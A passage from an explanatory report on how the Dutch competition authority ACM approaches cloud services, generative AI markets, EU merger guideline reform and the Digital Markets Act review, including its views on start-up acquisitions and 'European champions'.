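The ACM supports the Data Act's sharing rules for smart devices. Its plans for 2026 included a study of data sharing in the car industry and a system for complaints about companies that refuse to share. It also supervises data intermediaries, which connect those who have data with those who want it. The ACM accepts that trade secrets and privacy can justify limits on sharing.

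It calls data a raw material for new products and services, but its 2026 priorities do not discuss data for training AI models.

### From cloud services to AI

The ACM itself has rarely linked its cloud work to AI. In 2022 it mentioned AI and machine learning as examples of cloud services, and Google's Tensor chips as an example of research spending. De Bijl came closest to a wider claim when he named "AI tools", alongside communications, data storage and payment systems, as infrastructure that gives power to whoever controls access to it, but his proposals concerned only cloud services.

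The ACM's 2026 priorities discuss AI in search engines, AI that helps companies mislead consumers, and chatbots in customer service, but include no work on the market for foundation models. The priorities, the speech, and the five regulators' report do not examine the supply of AI chips or of compute for training models.

Any broader application to AI is therefore an inference, and the cloud study fits some AI companies better than others. A start-up that builds a chatbot with a cloud provider's own machine-learning tools would face much the same lock-in as any other software company. A developer that rents only computing power might find it easier to leave, since the ACM found that customers who buy only infrastructure can switch more easily. But it may struggle to find another provider with enough spare chips. The Data Act gives customers a right to leave a provider but does not require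 other providers to have capacity for them.

The ACM is concerned about suppliers that compete with their own customers. It has described this conflict for video and music streaming but not for AI models, though the concern also applies to cloud providers that make AI models, such as Google.

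## What has the ACM contributed to the EU debate on generative AI?

In January 2024 the European Commission opened a public debate on competition in generative AI and asked, among other things, about companies that both sell cloud services and make AI models. It has since reviewed the DMA and begun to rewrite its merger guidelines. The ACM gave detailed advice on mergers, but that advice was not about AI. The ACM also belongs to European groups that have written about AI, though it is unclear how much it contributed to their work.

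### The Commission's call for contributions

The call ran from 9 January to 11 March 2024. It also covered virtual worlds, which are lasting online environments where people meet, play or shop. The Commission said it took an early interest because a few companies in older digital markets had gained positions that authorities later found hard to challenge.

The European Commission's call, *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, has twelve questions on generative AI. The Commission asked what developers need to build a model, what keeps newcomers out and whether open-source models can compete with proprietary ones. It also asked whether vertically integrated companies have an advantage, and why large companies invest in small developers or buy them. The last two questions were whether competition law and the Commission's methods of investigation needed to change.

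The Commission received about 120 contributions on generative AI, mostly from companies and their representatives. Academics, civil society groups, law firms and some competition authorities also replied. A workshop with three panel discussions followed on 28 June. In September, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), a brief by three Commission officials, summarised what the Commission had learned. It also draws on interviews and the Commission's own market investigations, which matters because many of the companies that replied had a commercial interest in the outcome. The brief does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

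### Inputs, integration and partnerships

The officials expected competition concerns over five inputs: data, AI chips, computing infrastructure, cloud capacity and technical expertise. They called these bottlenecks, meaning points in the supply chain where scarce resources, incompatible technology or poor access to customers make anticompetitive conduct easier. A bottleneck is not illegal in itself. A chip shortage, for example, may only mean that demand has grown faster than production.

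Kowalski and colleagues named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that offer cloud services, models and applications together. Besides money and computing capacity, these companies have long experience with the needs of business customers, including how they store data and what privacy rules they must follow. A start-up with an equally good model would still have to learn this.

Small developers often get their compute through a partnership with one of the large companies. This can help competition by letting in developers that could never have built their own data centres, but it can also make them dependent on a company that sells competing models. Distribution partnerships raise the same problem. A developer whose model becomes part of a popular office program gains millions of users at once, but the program's owner can then decide which other models those users see. The Commission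 asked companies for information about several investments of this kind and about deals to pre-install AI models on new devices.

Developers had found that models improve as they grow and learn from more data, so many people in the industry thought only very large companies could recover the cost of building them. A trend towards smaller models that run on a phone without an internet connection might reduce this advantage. But the officials' example was an agreement to put Google's models on Samsung phones, so smaller models will not necessarily come from smaller companies.

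### Did the ACM reply to the call?

It is unclear whether the ACM contributed to the call. Kowalski and colleagues did not name the contributors. They credited exchanges with the French, Hungarian, Portuguese and British authorities and the US Federal Trade Commission, but only as examples, so the ACM's absence from the list is weak evidence that it did not contribute. They also cited work on generative AI published by the French, Portuguese and British authorities, but the ACM had no comparable study. Austria's competition authority, by contrast, publicly announced a contribution.

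The highlights page of the annual report for 2024, ACM (2025), covers topics from the crowded electricity grid to misleading advertising in the video game Fortnite, but not generative AI. A short reply to a consultation could easily have been left out. If the ACM did reply by the deadline, it could not have discussed the outcome of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because Inflection announced its change of business eight days after the call closed.

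### Small companies that matter more than their sales suggest

The ACM's contribution on mergers is much easier to trace. The Commission assesses mergers using guidelines from 2004 and 2008, which national authorities also follow. It began consulting on new ones in May 2025, and the ACM replied in September with six recommendations. According to the ACM's summary, they concerned sustainability, media pluralism, buyer power, economic simulations, series of small acquisitions, and telecoms. None was about AI, but some of the reasoning would help an authority assess the purchase of an AI start-up.

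The ACM's *Public consultation on the Review of the Merger Guidelines* (2025) describes a method for dealing with a company that buys its competitors one at a time. An authority will probably notice the problem if a company's market share rises from 20 to 50 percent through one purchase, but if the company makes ten small purchases instead, each may look harmless, and the authority may not be entitled to review most of them. The ACM first used its method on Foresco, a supplier of wooden pallets that made 17 acquisitions between 2019 and 2025, 13 of them below the notification thresholds. When Foresco notified another purchase, the ACM considered its effects together with those of the earlier deals and any likely future ones. It approved the purchase because it found too little evidence of harm.

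Under this method, a target can matter more than its market share suggests if it was about to grow quickly, owns technology or know-how that other companies need to grow, or is a "maverick", a company that competes in an unusually disruptive way. Many AI start-ups would fit at least one of these descriptions, and a large company that bought several of them in a row would resemble Foresco. But the method helps only if the authority has the power to review at least one of the deals. The ACM also stated that it did not address killer acquisitions.

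The ACM also warned that merger simulations can understate the loss of a small, emerging competitor, because they start from the market as it is today. These simulations are economic models that estimate how prices will change after a merger, and the ACM had used them in seven cases in six years. If a new chatbot has 2 percent of paying users, a simulation will tend to predict only a small price rise after a larger rival buys it. Without the merger, the chatbot might have reached 20 percent in three years, or might have forced the rival to improve its product. Since this is uncertain, the authority would need other evidence, such as the start-up's business plan or the buyer's internal emails.

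### New business models and harm in the future

The Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026, and the ACM responded on 26 June. Its response, *Public consultation on draft Merger Guidelines* (2026), does not mention AI either, but its first suggestion suits AI markets well. The draft lists factors besides price on which companies compete, such as quality, innovation and privacy. The ACM wanted to add the business model, and gave digital markets as an example. It argued that a company might buy a rival with a new business model to stop it from upsetting the existing market.

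Suppose a search engine funded by advertisements bought an AI company that answers questions for a monthly fee. If the two services were equally good, comparing their quality would reveal little. But the purchase would still remove a company that could have shown that people will pay for search without advertisements. The ACM's wording would make it easier for an authority to count that as a loss.

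The ACM also wanted the guidelines to give as much attention to future harm as to future benefits, and to explain how authorities should discount both. Discounting means giving less weight to an effect the later it occurs. If a merger will cost consumers 100 million euros in ten years, that loss counts as 74 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, but as only 39 million at 10 percent. A high rate would therefore favour the purchase of a start-up whose products are years away from the market, but it would also reduce the weight of benefits the buyer promises for the distant future.

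Another suggestion concerned digital autonomy. The draft allows authorities to consider resilience, meaning the ability of the EU's internal market to withstand serious shocks. The ACM found it unclear whether this includes digital autonomy, for example when two European digital companies merge. It had faced a similar question in its February 2026 decision on a merger between the IT companies Kyndryl Nederland and Solvinity. In that decision, it considered whether concerns about digital autonomy resulted from a loss of competition, and whether the merger would affect customers who wanted digital sovereignty.

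The same approach could apply to AI. If two companies that supply AI models to hospitals merged, an authority could ask whether too many hospitals would depend on one system. Under the ACM's approach, the authority would have to connect this risk to the loss of competition, so dependence on foreign technology would not be enough on its own.

### European champions

The ACM advised the European Commission against relaxing EU merger rules for reasons based mainly on size, and agrees with it that creating "European champions" should not be an objective in itself. Some politicians and companies want the rules relaxed so that European companies can grow large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. Their argument has appeal in AI, where training a leading model is very expensive.

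The ACM accepts that companies need scale and money to compete globally, and that mergers across European borders can help. But it objects that a champion created by weakening competition may harm the smaller businesses that supply it or buy from it. If Europe's two best model developers merged, European companies that wanted a local supplier might have only one to choose from. On the ACM's reasoning, the developers would have to show with evidence that the merger's benefits outweighed this loss.

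Another part of the ACM's advice could make that easier for them. The draft guidelines count a merger's benefits to society only if consumers value them and the benefits fully compensate nearly all the consumers the merger harms. The ACM considers this too strict and wants authorities to weigh benefits that serve recognised EU goals, even if individual customers would not pay for them. The two developers could then argue that their merger made Europe less dependent on American AI, which is close to the argument for a champion.

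The ACM warned against "resilience-washing", where companies present an ordinary merger as a contribution to Europe's security, and it wanted authorities to count harm to society as well as benefits. But it accepted that many of these effects are hard to measure and that authorities may have to rely on qualitative evidence. How well its safeguards work would depend on how sceptical authorities are of companies' claims.

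The competition authorities of seven medium-sized EU countries (Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal) jointly welcomed the draft on 2 July 2026, according to the Irish authority (CCPC, 2026). They also cautioned against relaxing merger control for the sake of scale, and much of their wording matches the ACM's submission of the week before. They wanted to protect "ecosystems", meaning the many suppliers, innovators and smaller companies in a market. Kowalski and colleagues had used the same word for the linked products of a single large company, which is almost the opposite concern.

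The phrase "European champions" comes from the ACM's submission and from its news item about the joint statement, *Competition authorities support the new European Merger Guidelines*. The joint statement does not use the phrase or mention AI. The Commission expected to complete its review of the merger guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

### The review of the Digital Markets Act

The Commission asked about AI more directly when it reviewed the DMA. It opened a general consultation in July 2025 and a separate one on AI in August. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), 97 respondents answered the AI questionnaire. More than half were businesses or trade associations, and two were gatekeepers. About 35 percent of respondents declared a link with a gatekeeper, though this could be just an ordinary commercial relationship. The document groups respondents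 by type without naming them, so it is unclear whether the ACM replied.

Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly, for example by requiring phone operating systems to work equally well with rival AI assistants. Many others wanted to change the law, for instance by adding a category for AI models and chatbots. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, argued that competition in AI was strong and that new rules would be premature.

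In April 2026 the European Commission concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". It reasoned that the main obligations had applied for only about two years and that several cases were still under way. It also noted that the DMA already covers some uses of AI. For example, Microsoft had let users reassign the keyboard key for its Copilot assistant to other AI services. Besides its cloud investigations, the Commission described four cases that involve AI.

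| Subject | Law | Step the Commission took |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Android features for other developers, including rival AI services | DMA | Opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do |
| Access to Google's search data, possibly including access for chatbots | DMA | Opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do |
| Google's use of online content for AI | Competition law | Opened an investigation in December 2025 |
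| Meta's policy of keeping rival AI providers off WhatsApp | Competition law | Warned Meta in February 2026 that it might impose interim measures |

These cases involve companies that were already gatekeepers. The DMA is harder to apply to a specialised AI developer. A service normally qualifies if it has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years, and if its owner is large enough. A chatbot that first reached these numbers in 2025 would not qualify until after the end of 2027. Some respondents thought this too slow for AI. The Commission replied that it can use a market investigation to designate a company sooner. It also left open whether to treat some AI services as virtual assistants, which the DMA already covers, or to investigate whether AI needs its own category.

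### The High-Level Group's paper on AI

The Commission also took advice from the DMA High-Level Group, in which representatives of six European regulatory bodies and networks discuss how the DMA fits with other laws. The ACM belongs to two networks that nominate representatives to the group, BEREC as a telecoms regulator and the European Competition Network (ECN) as a competition authority. The ECN brings together the Commission and the national competition authorities, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Joint Statement by the European Competition Network (ECN)* (2026), in which the network supported call-in powers. The Commission's public accounts of the group's meetings do not identify the national authorities that took part, so they give no basis for attributing the group's views on AI to the ACM.

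The DMA High-Level Group issued a *Public Statement on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2024. Its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* gives a fuller account. The joint paper grew out of a discussion paper that the Commission presented to the group's AI sub-group in April 2025, so the Commission shaped the argument from the start.

The European Commission's documents give different dates for the joint paper. Its *Fifth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2025) reports that the group endorsed the paper on 12 December 2025. That report appeared the same day, so it is better evidence than the Commission's later staff document, which gives 11 December. The copy in the Commission's register is stamped 17 December, probably the date of filing. Denmark's competition authority (KFST) linked to the paper in its September 2026 brief, *Kunstig intelligens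 og samspillet mellem EU's digitale regler*, and has an undated copy on its website.

In the register copy of the DMA High-Level Group's paper, the sub-group proposes to "establish mechanisms" for cooperation between regulators, but in the Danish copy it proposes only to "explore possible mechanisms". The Commission's report of the meeting also uses "explore", which suggests that the group endorsed the more cautious version.

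Both versions set out the same two competition concerns. The first is access to infrastructure and customers. AI services depend on a few cloud providers, and gatekeepers are building AI into products that people already use. This gives gatekeepers a reason to favour their own assistants and makes users less likely to look for others. Publishers may lose visitors if an AI system answers questions above the links to their websites.

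The second concern is data, especially on how people use AI. When someone rephrases a question or rejects an answer, the developer can learn what went wrong and improve the service. A better service attracts more users, who generate more data. The group thought gatekeepers could gain an "unmatchable advantage" by combining exclusive partnerships with data that only they hold. It did not estimate how large this advantage is. Public datasets would not fully replace records of how people use a particular assistant, though some respondents to the Commission's AI consultation thought they reduced the problem.

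The group wanted the Commission to clarify which AI services the DMA covers. An AI feature may be part of a search engine that is already subject to the rules, or a separate service that is not. Without clarification, a company could offer nearly the same function in both forms and face different duties for each. In March 2026 the group returned to the subject and discussed current enforcement on AI and cloud services, according to the European Commission's *Sixth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2026).

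### BEREC's response

BEREC also replied to the general DMA consultation in its own name, covering AI, cloud services, messaging, data collection and cooperation between authorities. It thought the DMA was already helping businesses and users but that new challenges called for "a targeted adaptation" of the law. The Commission, however, decided against revising the DMA for now.

BEREC's response is a collective position, so it does not show whether the ACM argued for it, wanted to go further or had doubts about changing the DMA so soon.

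### The ACM board on large technology companies

The ACM's board has expressed a clearer view of large technology companies in general than of the AI market. In the foreword to the 2024 annual report, board members Martijn Snoep, Manon Leijten and Martijn Ridderbos wrote that Big Tech had made very high profits for years at the expense of others, and used this as an example of what happens when companies have market power. They did not say whether they expected the same in generative AI, where many developers were still spending heavily to win customers.

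According to the same report, the ACM's advisory council intended to spend part of 2025 on what AI means for the way markets work. The council, an independent group of four people that the board set up in 2024, advises the board on strategy and organisation but not on individual decisions. Its work could therefore influence how much attention the ACM gives to AI, but not the result of a particular merger or abuse case.
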